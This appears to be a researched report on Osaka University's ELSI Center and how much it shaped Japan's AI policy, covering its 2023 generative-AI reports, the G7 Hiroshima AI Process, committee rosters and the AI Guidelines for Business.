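# The Osaka University ELSI Center in Japan's AI policy debates

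## The center, and how experts enter Japanese AI policy

The Research Center on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues (ELSI Center) at Osaka University studies the problems that new technologies raise outside engineering. The university founded it in April 2020. Its researchers come from law, ethics, sociology, the study of risk and other fields, including musicology. They work on AI as well as quantum computing, face recognition and brain science.

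In the center's first years, Japan was working out how to govern AI. In 2023 it led the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed on principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI. In 2024 two ministries issued the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, and in 2025 parliament passed the AI Promotion Act. Researchers from the center gave their views throughout, but it is hard to tell whether those views changed what the government wrote. The answer depends on what kind of institution the center is and how Japanese ministries take advice.

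### ELSI, from the genome project to Japan

The idea behind the center's name comes from the United States. James Watson, the molecular biologist who headed the Human Genome Project, told a press conference on 1 October 1988 that 3% of the project's research money should fund work on its "ethical, legal and social implications" (ELSI). *第12回 ELSIとデジタル立憲主義* (2026), an essay on ELSI and digital constitutionalism in the Japanese publisher's web magazine webあかし, describes the episode and notes that it was odd for a science project to fund research that might slow it down.

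*社会技術としてのELSI対応* (Kishimoto 2025), a set of slides by Atsuo Kishimoto, then the center's director, describes what followed. The genome project's ELSI program started in 1990, its share of the external research budget later rose to at least 5%, and its work contributed to the US law against genetic discrimination. National projects in nanotechnology and neuroscience copied the approach. Europeans renamed it ELSA (A for "aspects") and in the 2010s shifted to "responsible research and innovation", or RRI, in which innovators and the public are supposed to respond to each other while the work is under way.

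Japan was slow to take up ELSI. According to Kishimoto, Japanese researchers used the term mostly in the life sciences, either as a synonym for bioethics or for everything that was not technology, and for a long time there was almost no funding for it. The government's Third Science and Technology Basic Plan, for 2006–2010, had a section on ethical, legal and social issues. According to the webあかし essay, the emphasis on ELSI was strong up to the fifth plan and has been weaker since. *Expansion of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications in Science and Technology Policy* (Hishiyama, 2022) instead describes growth, from genome editing and AI to economic security. It argues that ELSI fits the sixth plan's call for "comprehensive knowledge" because it relies mainly on the humanities and social sciences. The two accounts are compatible if the plans used the term less while ELSI work spread to more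 fields. Osaka University opened its center in 2020, several other universities followed, and the webあかし essay describes an "ELSI boom".

### What the center does

The center's Japanese name means roughly "research center for co-creating social technology". "Social technology" is the know-how that gets an invention from the laboratory into use, and Kishimoto describes two ways of failing without it. In one, a company launches something that uses personal data and a public outcry follows. In the other, managers ask what the ministries think and what competitors are doing, worry about what happens if something goes wrong, and suspend the research until somebody else has decided what is acceptable.

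His remedy starts by separating ethics, law and social opinion. Ethics are the norms people ought to rely on; they are fairly stable and law rests on them, whereas social opinion is unstable. Companies used to decide what was acceptable by asking the legal department about the law and the publicity department about the public mood. But the law usually lags behind new technology (the "pacing problem"), and obeying it does not protect anyone from a public outcry, so companies have to rely more on ethics.

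The center tried this on its own university, which wanted face recognition at its entrances. From January to March 2024, staff mapped the flow of data, listed the people affected and what needed protecting, and identified thirteen risks, including false matches and the position of people who could not or would not use the system. They scored each risk from 1 to 4 for impact and for likelihood, chose countermeasures, and scored the risks again to see what remained. The trial opened at 27 places on campus in June. That month the center published the assessment as an ELSI NOTE, part of the numbered series of short reports that contains much of its work. The series had reached number 67 by February 2026, according to the center.

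The Osaka University ELSI Center gives its size in three annual reports, *年次報告書 2022* (2024), *年次報告書 2023* and *年次報告書 2024*.

| Division | Head | Task | Staff, March 2023 | January 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | Masaki Fukuda | Governance and research methods | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Practice | Atsuo Kishimoto | Joint projects with other researchers and companies | 8 | 12 | 11 |
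| Collaboration | Ekou Yagi | Carrying citizens' views to industry and government | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In March 2025, another 42 people held joint appointments alongside main posts elsewhere in the university, and 23 more were invited researchers. The largest division works with companies, while the only division whose stated task mentions government is the smallest.

### Company money, and the case against ELSI

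Between April 2020 and March 2025 the center ran ten projects with nine outside partners. The first partner was the advertising group Dentsu, which commissioned research on data businesses in January 2021. Mercari, which runs an online marketplace for second-hand goods, began a joint project that April. NEC (face recognition), Ricoh and the research laboratories of the broadcaster NHK joined in 2022, and PwC Consulting and the surveying firm Kumonos joined in 2023. Mitsubishi Electric joined in 2024 to study how to assess the risks of particular uses of generative AI, and an NTT laboratory joined the same year. Mercari and the university were due to open a joint laboratory inside the center in July 2025. Osaka already had 24 such laboratories, none in the humanities or social sciences.

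Some of these ties are close. An NEC employee worked at the center on secondment from May 2023 to March 2025, and in August 2023 the center and Mercari's research arm, R4D, agreed to share a researcher's appointment. NEC sells face recognition, and its joint project with the center produced a guide to using the technology properly and a method for assessing the risks, which NEC began testing in its own business in April 2024. Mercari runs a resale marketplace, so it has an obvious interest in how new consoles are sold. R4D has announced a report by three of the center's researchers, including Kishimoto, that compares Nintendo's sales strategies for the Switch 2 in Japan and the US.

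None of this shows that a company distorted a finding. The center also has public funders, including Japan's Moonshot research program, a government agency's ELSI program and, since February 2025, a European Union project on AI ethics. But the annual reports list partners, topics and dates without funding amounts, so they do not show how much the center depends on companies.

The center regards working inside companies as research in itself. *The Role of Humanities and Social Sciences Researchers in Industry-Academia Joint Research* (Shikano, Higo and colleagues, 2024) presents the Mercari project as a case of industry and academia creating social technology and knowledge together. One of the paper's eleven authors, Mari Inoue, worked at Mercari's research arm, so it is a good source on what the partners thought they were doing but a weak one on independence.

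The webあかし essay makes a more basic criticism of ELSI as a method. If ELSI covers every non-technical issue, it argues, someone has to say what each perspective is for. Otherwise organizations will do ELSI research vaguely, to dodge responsibility for what they release. Kishimoto's separation of ethics, law and society partly answers this criticism, but it does not address the essay's harder questions: which projects must have an ELSI study, who pays for it and keeps it independent, and whether a bad result can force a project to change or stop. The essay leans towards making such studies a condition of doing certain research, perhaps by law, but concedes that a legal duty would need its own justification.

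Another complaint is that ELSI is out of date and that RRI has replaced it. The essay borrows an answer from the philosopher Enomoto, who has written several ELSI NOTEs. "ELSI" can mean the issues, the general activity of dealing with them early, or particular past programs such as the genome project's. The complaint makes sense only if ELSI means those past programs. RRI is one way of carrying on the general activity.

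The essay is about science and technology in general and treats AI as one application. Its questions still apply with some force to Japanese AI ethics, where much of the work involves companies examining their own products with academic help. When a company commissions an ELSI study, it decides how much authority the study has.

### Soft law and hard law

Soft law means guidelines and principles that carry no legal penalty, unlike hard law, which is binding statute. A ministry can issue a guideline without a vote in parliament and revise it a year later, which is attractive when technology changes faster than legislation. But a company that ignores a guideline faces only embarrassment or awkward questions from customers.

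In practice the two depend on each other. Kishimoto gives the example of Japan's personal information law, which used to consist mainly of formal rules that companies could check off. A 2020 amendment added a ban on using personal data in ways likely to encourage illegal or "unjust" acts. Courts would normally settle what such a standard means case by case. Until they do, he argues, companies have to assess the risks themselves before launch and be able to show that none is ethically unacceptable. A vague clause in a statute therefore creates demand for guidance and for people who can write it.

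### How an expert gets in

Experts usually enter Japanese AI policy through an expert committee. A ministry that wants a new policy convenes the committee, chooses its members and staffs the secretariat with its own officials. Members speak at meetings and can submit papers. The secretariat prepares the agenda, drafts the report and decides how to word compromises, so a member who wants a change generally has to persuade the officials as well as the other members.

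The Cabinet Secretariat's *第２回データ利活用制度・システム検討会* (2025), for example, contains the minutes of a two-hour meeting of a study group on data use, held on the morning of 21 January 2025. The twelve members who attended came from universities, law firms, a think tank, the manufacturer Hitachi, the drug industry, the business federation Keidanren and a consumer group. Two guest speakers joined them, including the head of the data protection regulator's secretariat. Officials served as the group's secretariat.

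Officials can also hold a hearing, in which they question an outsider who need not belong to any committee. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しの検討の充実に向けた事務局ヒアリング 議事概要* (2024) summarizes a December 2024 hearing, held for a review of the personal information law, at which five officials listened to one law professor, Joji Shishido of the University of Tokyo. Shishido was also a member of the data study group that met seven weeks later. Some scholars advise officials through several channels at once, and a newer institution competes with them for the officials' attention.

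Anyone can submit a public comment. In *犯罪予防や安全確保のためのカメラ画像利用に関する有識者検討会報告書（案）に関する意見* (2023), JEITA, an electronics industry association, responds to a draft report on face recognition cameras. For each comment, JEITA gives the page, the change it wants and the reason. In one, it asks the regulator to say whether the report covers using camera images to improve the recognition software. A comment this specific is easy to check against the final report.

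### Seats on record

Fukuda, who heads the general research division, holds the clearest AI seat. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025; 2026), the rosters of its AI Network Society Promotion Council, list Fukuda as a member on 30 September 2025 and 7 August 2026. Osaka University's *ＡＩネットワークのガバナンスの在り方* (2022) describes Fukuda's research on the same subject, the governance of AI systems that interact over networks, with risks ranging from loss of control to opaque government decisions. Both roster dates fall after the AI Promotion Act passed, so the rosters alone do not show that Fukuda was on the council during any of the three episodes.

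The 2026 roster includes a second member from the center, specially appointed professor Shoko Suzuki, but her seat on the council predates her link to the center. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2024) already lists her as a member, with the title of professor emerita of Kyoto University, and the September 2025 roster still gives no Osaka affiliation. Osamu Sudo, the council's chair in 2024, headed the separate Chuo ELSI Center at Chuo University in Tokyo.

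For Kishimoto the record is thinner than his prominence suggests:

- On 30 October 2020 a committee of the education and science ministry on science and society received slides about the new center, Kishimoto (2020), in *大阪大学におけるELSIの取組*. They do not indicate whether he came as a member or as an invited speaker.
- CiNet's *検討会メンバー 一覧* (2022) names him as a member of a panel on AI that infers what people perceive from brain data. Ryuma Shineha, then an associate professor at the center, chaired it. CiNet is a brain research institute, and four government bodies, including the Cabinet Office, attended as observers.
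- In the year to March 2025 he became an expert adviser to one project that Osaka University carried out for the Japan Sports Agency.
- The profile in the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Atsuo Kishimoto* (2024) mentions several government councils. It names only the Radiation Council and gives no dates.

None of these is a confirmed seat on a ministry's own AI, data or face recognition committee. The center's annual reports have no section on government posts, so the lack of any mention there is not evidence either way. This also applies to Ryota Akasaka, an associate professor who works on avatar robots and on AI and copyright. The reports list his lectures and press comments but no government seat. Fumiko Kudo's seat is part of the history of the AI Promotion Act, and the membership of the guidelines committees is part of the history of the AI Guidelines for Business.

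### Four signs of weight

Since a list of seats cannot settle how much anyone mattered, it helps to look for the same four things in each episode.

- A seat on the body that discussed the policy. A member sees drafts and can object to them. With a dozen members in the room, though, a seat on its own says little about who moved the text.
- A signed submission: a paper, a set of slides or a public comment. This fixes what someone proposed and when, even if nobody acted on it.
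- A proposal traceable in the final text. The proposal has to come first, the earlier draft has to lack it and the final version has to contain it. The idea also has to be distinctive, because half the people in any AI consultation ask for transparency and respect for privacy.
- A citation in a government document. It shows that officials knew of the work and found it worth pointing to, though they may have wanted it only as background. The document does have to be the government's. The center's 2022 report lists a mention in a proposal by a Kansai business association, which is publicity for the center and tells us nothing about the ministries.

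Of the four signs of influence, a traceable proposal is the best evidence and the hardest to find, because the secretariat writes the text and seldom records who suggested each idea. Officials also read reports they never cite and call people they never list, so a researcher could have some influence without leaving any of these signs.

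## The generative AI reports of 2023 and the Hiroshima AI Process

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and generative AI, which produces text or images on request, soon became a political subject in Japan. In 2023, the center published two surveys of the issues raised by generative AI. ELSI NOTE 26 came out in April, five weeks before the G7 summit in Hiroshima, so officials could have used it. ELSI NOTE 30 followed in September, eight weeks before the G7 published its code of conduct for advanced AI.

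| 2023 | Osaka | Government and G7 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April | Center publishes NOTE 26 | |
| 17–18 April | University posts rules on generative AI; center issues press release on NOTE 26 | |
| 19–21 May | | Hiroshima summit calls for the Hiroshima AI Process |
| 26 May | | AI Strategy Council issues its provisional list of issues |
| Early September | Center publishes NOTE 30 | |
| 30 October | | G7 leaders welcome guiding principles and a code of conduct |
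| December | | G7 agrees the full policy framework |

### A snapshot of March 2023

Katirai, Ide and Kishimoto (2023) recorded the debate up to the end of March in NOTE 26, *An overview of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues (ELSI)* of generative AI, and warned that the situation might look quite different a week later. The 37-page report consists mostly of short entries compiled from news stories, company documents and research papers, many of them preprints.

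The latest event in the report is the Italian data protection authority's order against ChatGPT on 31 March, twelve days before publication, and some errors reflect the haste. The report dates a student poll about ChatGPT to January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out. The footnote for a claim about the environmental impact of language models cites a newspaper article on email scams. These errors are small, but an official would have needed to check the original sources before relying on any one entry.

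Work on AI ethics had already settled on three questions: whether developers collected and processed the training data properly, whether the algorithm is accurate and fair, and whether people use the results properly. Katirai and colleagues argue that generative AI adds another problem, because a model leaves out whatever nobody has digitized. Image generators, for example, produce Western art by default. Adding other art to the training data helps little because Western art dominates the internet.

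The report sorts the issues under seven headings and goes through them twice, once for image generators and once for text generators:

- data
- copyright
- bias
- privacy and security
- effects on the information environment
- effects on the natural environment
- risks from advanced AI systems

It then covers reactions in education, marketing, academic publishing, journalism, entertainment, the courts and medicine.

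Some headings are broader than they look. "Data", for example, includes *Time* magazine's finding that Kenyan workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labeling harmful text for OpenAI. The heading on advanced AI systems is the weakest. Its entries deal with whether AI art is good for artists, OpenAI's refusal to publish details of GPT-4, and a US senator who thought ChatGPT had taught itself chemistry. For the dangers that most concern AI safety researchers, such as the risk that a powerful model might make long-term plans or seek power, the report relies only on OpenAI's own list of twelve risks from GPT-4, which it summarizes in a box.

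Katirai and colleagues make hardly any recommendations, and they address none to a ministry. They write that someone needs to settle who is responsible when a language model gives false information, and they suggest crediting and paying artists as one way forward. The closing pages describe what others were doing, including the EU's draft AI Act, the US Copyright Office's new inquiry and an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

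### Who picked it up

The Osaka University ELSI Center says that it issued a press release about the report on 18 April and that the *Asahi Shimbun* ran a story five days later with a headline about Osaka University sorting out the issues around ChatGPT. The center also lists a *Nikkei* story from June and a *Yomiuri* story from November, but their headlines are about ELSI research in general.

The clearest effect was on the center's own university. On 17 April, Osaka posted rules on generative AI for students and staff, to which the center had contributed. *授業における生成AIの利用について* (Urata, 2023), from a staff seminar that September, includes a summary of the rules by ChatGPT. The summary contains warnings about false information, copyright and leaks of personal data, and a mention of the center's research on these issues. The center also began joint research with the university's data science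 institute on bias in image generators, one of the problems in NOTE 26.

Outside the university, slides from the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research list NOTE 26 first among their sources for categorizing the issues. But the foundation is a think tank and publishes a profile of Kishimoto, so the citation is weak evidence that the report had reached the government.

### The AI Strategy Council's list

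Any influence the report had would most likely show in *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), a provisional list of issues that the AI Strategy Council, the cabinet's expert council, issued five days after the summit. Eight members drew it up in discussions with officials. Three of them, including the chair, Yutaka Matsuo, came from the University of Tokyo, and none came from the Osaka center.

The list has seven risks: leaks of confidential or personal information, crimes becoming easier to commit, disinformation, more sophisticated cyberattacks, misuse in schools, copyright infringement and job losses. It cites neither the center nor NOTE 26. This omission means little by itself, because the footnotes refer only to the government's own strategies, principles and guidelines. A ministry or council paper elsewhere may cite one of the center's two reports, but no such citation has been found.

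All seven risks also appear somewhere in NOTE 26. The list's annex on other countries includes the Italian order, British security advice on language models and the open letter on a pause, all of which Katirai and colleagues had covered, but anyone following the news that spring would have known about them. The annex also covers China's draft rules and later events such as the lifting of the Italian order, so its compilers must have had other sources.

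The council's list does not mention the Kenyan data workers. The council treated energy as a problem of finding enough electricity for computing and did not mention environmental damage. Bias has two headings in NOTE 26 but only one sentence in the council's list, under the item on disinformation. Much of the list covers subjects that the center had not tried to address, such as computing power, Japanese-language data and the danger that Japan might fall behind by using too little AI.

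NOTE 26 and the council's questions match most closely on copyright. Katirai and colleagues explain that a 2018 amendment to Japanese copyright law allows the use of protected works for data analysis, including machine learning. They then ask how much a person must contribute for an AI-generated image to be protected by copyright, and whether an image infringes if it resembles another image, whether or not that image was in the training data. The council also wanted to clarify when AI output is protected and when using it infringes. But Katirai and colleagues refer readers to a *Wired* column by the lawyer Tasuku Mizuno on these questions, so even a close match would not show that the council drew on the center's work. The council also asked when training on protected works unfairly harms their owners. NOTE 26 does not mention the 2018 amendment's exception for such cases.

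Education is one area where the center's work developed after the government had taken up the issue. The evidence in NOTE 26 is mostly American. It includes a Stanford student poll in which 17% of 4,497 respondents had used ChatGPT for assignments or exams. Of those users, about 60% had used it to brainstorm and outline, and only 5.5% had submitted its text with little or no editing. The report also relays advice to set essays about personal experience or about events too recent to be in ChatGPT's training data.

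Six weeks later, the council worried about AI's effects on homework and children's creativity, but it also hoped AI could adapt lessons to each pupil and save teachers time. It expected the education ministry to produce guidelines before the summer.

The center's own analysis came later. Kishimoto (2025), in *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that older educational AI only analyzed students, whereas students use generative AI themselves, which increases both the risks and the benefits. NOTE 26 does not make this distinction, which is more useful to a school than a list of incidents. In August of that year, more than two years after the council's list, *Collection of national and international cases to examine ELSI* (Wakabayashi and Kishimoto, 2025) added Japanese and foreign cases from education.

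### NOTE 30 and the turn to policy

The same three researchers wrote NOTE 30, *Overview of Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues (ELSI) in Generative AI: Focusing on Global Policy Trends* (Kishimoto, Katirai and Ide, 2023), with Kishimoto now as first author. It covers April to August 2023 in 67 pages. Policy had filled only the last few pages of NOTE 26. On 20 September, Kishimoto gave Osaka's teaching staff a lecture on generative AI and global policy.

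By February 2026, the university's repository had counted 2,811 accesses to NOTE 30 (Kishimoto and colleagues) and 13,607 to NOTE 26 (Katirai and colleagues). NOTE 26's five-month head start cannot explain much of the gap after nearly three years. Press coverage and its release when ChatGPT was new may have helped it more.

NOTE 30 was published too late to influence the summit or the council's list. On 7 September, within days of NOTE 30's publication, G7 ministers announced that they would develop a code of conduct. The paper could in principle have reached the officials working on the code, but they had little time left.

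### What the Hiroshima AI Process produced

In their communiqué of 20 May 2023, G7 leaders told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process by the end of the year, according to 上河辺 (2023). *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* is a two-part account written for the Japanese digital policy foundation JIPDEC. Japanese officials already had several years of their own work on AI guidelines and principles to draw on. At a G7 meeting in 2016, Japan's communications minister had proposed guidelines for AI research and development. As 上河辺 recounts, the ministry then published draft guidelines for AI developers in 2017 and guidelines for AI use in 2019, the year the Japanese government also took its principles for "human-centric" AI to the G20.

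In their statement of 30 October, the leaders of the G7 (2023) stressed both the potential of advanced AI and the need to manage its risks. They welcomed a set of guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct for organizations that develop such systems. Both documents are soft law, and each has eleven points. Under the code, developers should test systems before release, watch for misuse afterwards, publish what their systems can and cannot do, and protect personal data and intellectual property. They should also help users recognize AI-generated content, for example through watermarks.

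In December the G7 combined these texts into a wider framework that also included an OECD report on generative AI, plans for joint projects, and principles for everyone involved with AI, including users.

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business incorporated the principles in April 2024. The next month, Japan launched a "Friends Group" of countries that support the process, with 49 initial members. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system in which companies describe how they follow the code, and the first reports, from 20 organizations, came out that April. The system makes companies easier to compare, but they write their own answers and face no penalty for a poor one.

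The center's influence on these texts is hard to trace, as the example of testing before release shows. NOTE 26 describes how OpenAI had more than fifty outside experts attack GPT-4 to find its weaknesses, a method called red teaming. The G7 code also recommends red teaming, but the method was already standard at the leading companies, so the recommendation need not have come from the center. NOTE 26 also reports a more unusual proposal by Aviv Ovadya, one of the testers, for "violet teaming", in which experts, affected groups and ordinary citizens would deliberate on what safeguards a model needs. The code does not include this idea, which might have suggested a link to the center.

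The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives took a much more direct route. In September 2023, its *AI の責任ある展開に向けて* addressed recommendations to the Hiroshima AI Process by name. It asked the G7 to support a continuing forum for governments, companies and others, and to make different countries' AI rules work together without forcing them to be identical. Arisa Ema, a researcher at the institute, sat on the AI Strategy Council, which had promised to contribute to the process. G7 leaders had already discussed making their rules work together, so the G7 texts could match these recommendations without having been influenced by them. Still, the institute had a researcher on a council close to the process and a signed proposal, and there is no record of the center having either.

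### The center's international contacts

The center's strongest connection to the G7 is one researcher, Fumiko Kudo. According to *Fumiko Kudo*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy site, in 2023 she organized the Digital Transformation Summit, an official G7 event for governments and business. The G7 digital ministers cited the summit in their declaration. The profile does not give her employer at the time, and she had earlier worked at the World Economic Forum's technology policy center in Japan, so it is unclear whether she did this work for the ELSI Center. Organizing the summit gave her access to the G7, but it does not show that she helped draft the declaration. She joined a Cabinet Office study group later, in 2024.

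The Osaka University ELSI Center did not list any involvement in the Hiroshima AI Process among its international activities for the year to March 2024. That March it helped run a workshop called "ELSI Hiroshima" with Hiroshima University, but the workshop was training for young researchers. Kishimoto did belong to an AI group within U7+, an alliance of universities that dates from France's G7 presidency in 2019. The group, led by the University of Montreal, published a book on human-centered AI for policymakers, auditors and users in March 2024, after the G7 had finished its texts.

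Yuko Harayama, who headed the Tokyo support center of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, visited the ELSI Center on 3 October 2024. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Exchange of Views on Future Collaboration with the Osaka University Research Center* (2024) describes presentations by both sides and a conversation between Harayama and Kudo about the legal aspects of AI, but no agreement or joint project. AIOLIA, an EU project on AI ethics that helps fund the ELSI Center, began in February 2025, fourteen months after the G7 agreed its framework.

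## The AI Guidelines for Business of 2024

The AI Guidelines for Business are voluntary guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI. The center had a better chance of influencing the guidelines than of influencing the G7 texts, because one of its professors sat on a council that the government consulted about the guidelines.

### How two ministries wrote them

By 2023 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) had two sets of guidelines, one on developing AI and one on using it. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) added a third in 2022, on how companies should put AI principles into practice. After the AI Strategy Council issued its list of issues in May 2023, the two ministries updated all three sets and combined them into one. As MIC and METI explain in *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), they ran the secretariat jointly. METI used an expert committee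 with a working group under it, and MIC used its AI Network Society Promotion Council and that council's AI governance group.

The ministries published a draft in December 2023 and took public comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024. On 14 March, both ministries' experts met online to discuss the comments and a revised draft. On 19 April, the AI Strategy Council approved version 1.0 without changes, circulating the papers instead of meeting. The ministries published it the same day.

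In their slides for the March meeting, the ministries traced each part of the text to its sources. The basic philosophy comes from the government's 2019 principles for human-centric AI and takes the OECD's principles into account. The duties of companies build on MIC's two older guidelines, and the advice on internal governance builds on METI's older guidelines. A part on advanced AI comes from the Hiroshima AI Process. For the principles that apply to everyone, officials looked for common elements in ten documents, including texts from the EU, UNESCO and the US government. None came from the center or any university. Much of the content therefore existed before the drafting began, which limited what any one expert could add.

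The wording still changed after the March meeting. In the March slides, a company that uses AI to help evaluate people should involve human judgment "within a reasonable range". That limit is gone from 飯野 (2024), *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, a METI official's slides on the final version. There, the company must account for its evaluation on the basis of reasonable human judgment. Companies that base a business decision on an AI output no longer have to notify everyone who needs to know about it and only have to provide information within reason. Neither change is distinctive enough to attribute to a particular expert.

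### What companies should do

The guidelines set out ten principles: human-centered AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation. Under the guidelines, companies should match their precautions to the size and likelihood of each risk. The main text covers aims and duties, and a long appendix has practical methods, checklists and examples.

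The most developed example is an AI system for hiring. "Company A" collects past application forms and the resulting hiring decisions from recruiters across its group, including those abroad, and trains a model on them. Recruiters use the model's output as a reference when they screen new applications.

| Role | In the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company A's AI development department | Handle training data lawfully, check for bias, document how the model was built, explain how to use it safely |
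| Provider | Its systems and staff development departments | Keep to the uses the developer intended, check outputs regularly for bias, tell users about risks and limits |
| Business user | Recruiters across the group | Follow the provider's instructions, take care with personal data, apply human judgment and explain decisions |

If the group's recruiters used to favor men, the model could learn to do the same. 飯野 mentions a hiring system at an IT company that discriminated against women. The guidelines acknowledge that developers cannot remove bias completely, so the provider has to keep checking the outputs and the recruiter has to think before relying on them.

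The job applicant is in a weaker position. The guidelines give neither duties nor rights to people who use AI outside work or are merely affected by it. Recruiters should set up a contact point for questions "within a reasonable range", but an applicant whose questions go unanswered cannot use the guidelines to demand a reply.

### Agents, robots and version 1.2

The ministries treat the guidelines as a "living document". They made a small update, version 1.01, in November 2024 and followed it with version 1.1. According to METI slides published by JIPDEC (2025), the ministries update the guidelines once or twice a year, with no fixed schedule.

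Version 1.2 came out on 31 March 2026. As the lawyer 簑田 explains in *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）のポイント*, one of its most important additions concerns AI agents, which act on their own to reach a goal, and "physical AI", which acts on the real world through machines such as robots and self-driving cars. The new risks include unintended actions, more openings for attackers, and systems too complicated to control easily. Companies should build in points where a person decides, give a system only the permissions it needs, and handle data left on hardware carefully.

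The update also covers companies with more than one role. A company that fine-tunes a model and provides the resulting system is both developer and provider. One that uses an AI coding tool to build a system and offers that system to others is both user and provider. For newcomers, the ministries prepared a draft handbook and a chatbot that answers questions about the guidelines.

Another change is closer to the center's field. Version 1.1 classed discriminatory output as a technical risk. Version 1.2 moved it to the social risks, under ethics and law, because whether an output is discriminatory depends on legal and ethical judgment as well as on the technology. ELSI research starts from much the same distinction, but most lawyers would too, and the committees included many lawyers. No known proposal by the center matches the change.

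### The METI rosters

METI's committee had 18 members in March 2024. Its chair, Toshiya Watanabe, came from the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, which had sent recommendations to the Hiroshima AI Process six months earlier. The other members included academics and representatives of AI companies, law firms and consumer groups. The working group had 11 members, eight of them listed as lawyers, and the Boston Consulting Group helped METI run the secretariat.

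No one from the center, including its visiting staff, appears on either list, on the committee's roster for its second meeting, or on IPA's roster for March 2026, *第9回 AI事業者ガイドライン 検討会 委員名簿*. The Fukuda on METI's committee is an IBM research director, not the center's Masaki Fukuda.

In March 2024, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo sat on METI's committee, MIC's governance group and the AI Strategy Council, so she could comment on the guidelines at three points.

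### The MIC rosters

Masaki Fukuda was on the MIC council when the ministries wrote version 1.0 of the guidelines. The council's rosters for March 2024, 19 April 2024, March 2025 and November 2025 all list him with his post at the center.

The Osaka University ELSI Center's *member list* also names Shoko Suzuki, a member of the council, and Hiroyuki Sanbe, a member of the governance group, as guest professors. The list is undated, but it includes an NEC employee whose secondment ended in March 2025, so Suzuki's link to Osaka probably predates 2026, when the council's rosters first mention it. MIC lists Sanbe only as a lawyer, from 2024 through August 2026, but he worked with the center and, with Fukuda, helped write an August 2024 ELSI NOTE on virtual spaces.

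MIC published attendance lists for joint meetings of the council and the governance group held in June 2023 (*ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第24回） ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第20回） 合同会議 議事概要*, 2023), December 2023, March 2024, March 2025 and March 2026.

| Meeting | Stage of the guidelines | Fukuda | Suzuki | Sanbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2023 | A month after the AI Strategy Council's list | Present | Present | Present |
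| 20 December 2023 | Month of the first draft | Present | Present | Absent |
| 14 March 2024 | Public comments and draft of version 1.0 | Present | Present | Absent |
| 7 March 2025 | Revision planned for that month | Present | Present | Present |
| 12 March 2026 | Nineteen days before version 1.2 | Present | Present | Absent |

Fukuda's attendance at every stage is the best evidence so far that the center had access to the people writing Japan's AI policy. His role also had some substance, as MIC's work plan for the year to March 2025 assigned the two bodies to choose what to update, review the wording and supply examples.

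But Fukuda was one of 40 council members. The meeting on 14 March 2024 lasted 90 minutes and had 53 members and stand-ins from the four groups, which left less than two minutes each to discuss the public comments and the whole draft. Members may well have sent written remarks or spoken to officials privately. No specific change in the guidelines is known to be linked to Fukuda, and his views were not necessarily those of the center.

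### The Chuo ELSI Center

The Chuo ELSI Center had a more senior position through its director, Osamu Sudo, who chaired the MIC council when the ministries wrote version 1.0. He was still director and chair in March 2025. Susumu Hirano, a dean at Chuo University, was the council's vice-chair and led its governance group. By August 2026 Sudo had become an adviser to the center but still chaired the council.

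A chair usually has more contact with the secretariat than an ordinary member and more influence over meetings, so judging by seats alone, Chuo was better placed than Osaka. Osaka University's president, Shojiro Nishio, was one of the council's three advisers, but he served as head of the university and had no post at its ELSI Center. Sudo's position as chair doesn't show that the Chuo ELSI Center wrote any of the guidelines, since he may have been chosen for his own standing.

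The two centers also held an "ELSI University Summit" together at Chuo on 15 and 16 March 2025, where universities, companies and government presented work mainly on AI. Kishimoto, Akasaka and Kudo spoke for Osaka. The summit came a week after the council's meeting that month. Given its date, it is unlikely to have been a source for version 1.0, but the contacts could have mattered for later versions.

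### Comments, citations and commentary

The center could also have given the ministries its views without a seat. METI's agenda for 14 March 2024 lists a compilation of the public comments and the government's replies as the first item. It is unclear whether anyone from the center sent a comment. The ministries also sought views from about 100 experts, including researchers, company staff and consumer groups, but their summary does not name them. There is no record of a hearing with the center on the guidelines.

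The ministries referred companies to outside work. The appendix to version 1.0 gives the example of a company that bases its own rules on a guide to generative AI from the Japan Deep Learning Association. Version 1.2 added a report by another private body, the AI Governance Association, to help companies classify risks. An executive of that association was on MIC's governance group by November 2025 and attended the meeting in March 2026. The seat and the citation together are stronger evidence of influence than anything known about the Osaka center, though they don't prove that the executive suggested the report. None of the outside works mentioned in the ministries' summaries comes from the center.

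The center's researchers don't seem to have written much about the guidelines. In the year to March 2025 the center published sixteen ELSI NOTEs, on subjects from quantum technology to insect feed, and none has the guidelines in its title. In September 2024, Sanbe gave *Nikkei* an interview under a headline about Japan's urgent need to respond to AI regulation, where Europe and the US were ahead. The center also supported three events on how Japanese companies should prepare for the EU's AI Act. Its public work on AI rules that year seems to have focused more on Europe than on the guidelines METI and MIC had just issued.

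### The same problem inside companies

The center was meanwhile helping companies turn broad principles into decisions about particular products, a task the guidelines leave to the companies. Three of its projects are especially close to the guidelines.

The most concrete results were the face recognition guide and the risk assessment method from the NEC project. The partners announced both on 9 May 2024, three weeks after version 1.0 of the guidelines. A digital trust manager from NEC sat on MIC's governance group and attended its meetings in December 2023 and March 2024, so ideas from the project could have reached the ministry through the company, but there is no evidence that they did. The center scored risks by impact and likelihood when it assessed face recognition on its own campus, but this method is so common that finding it in the guidelines would be weak evidence of the center's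 influence.

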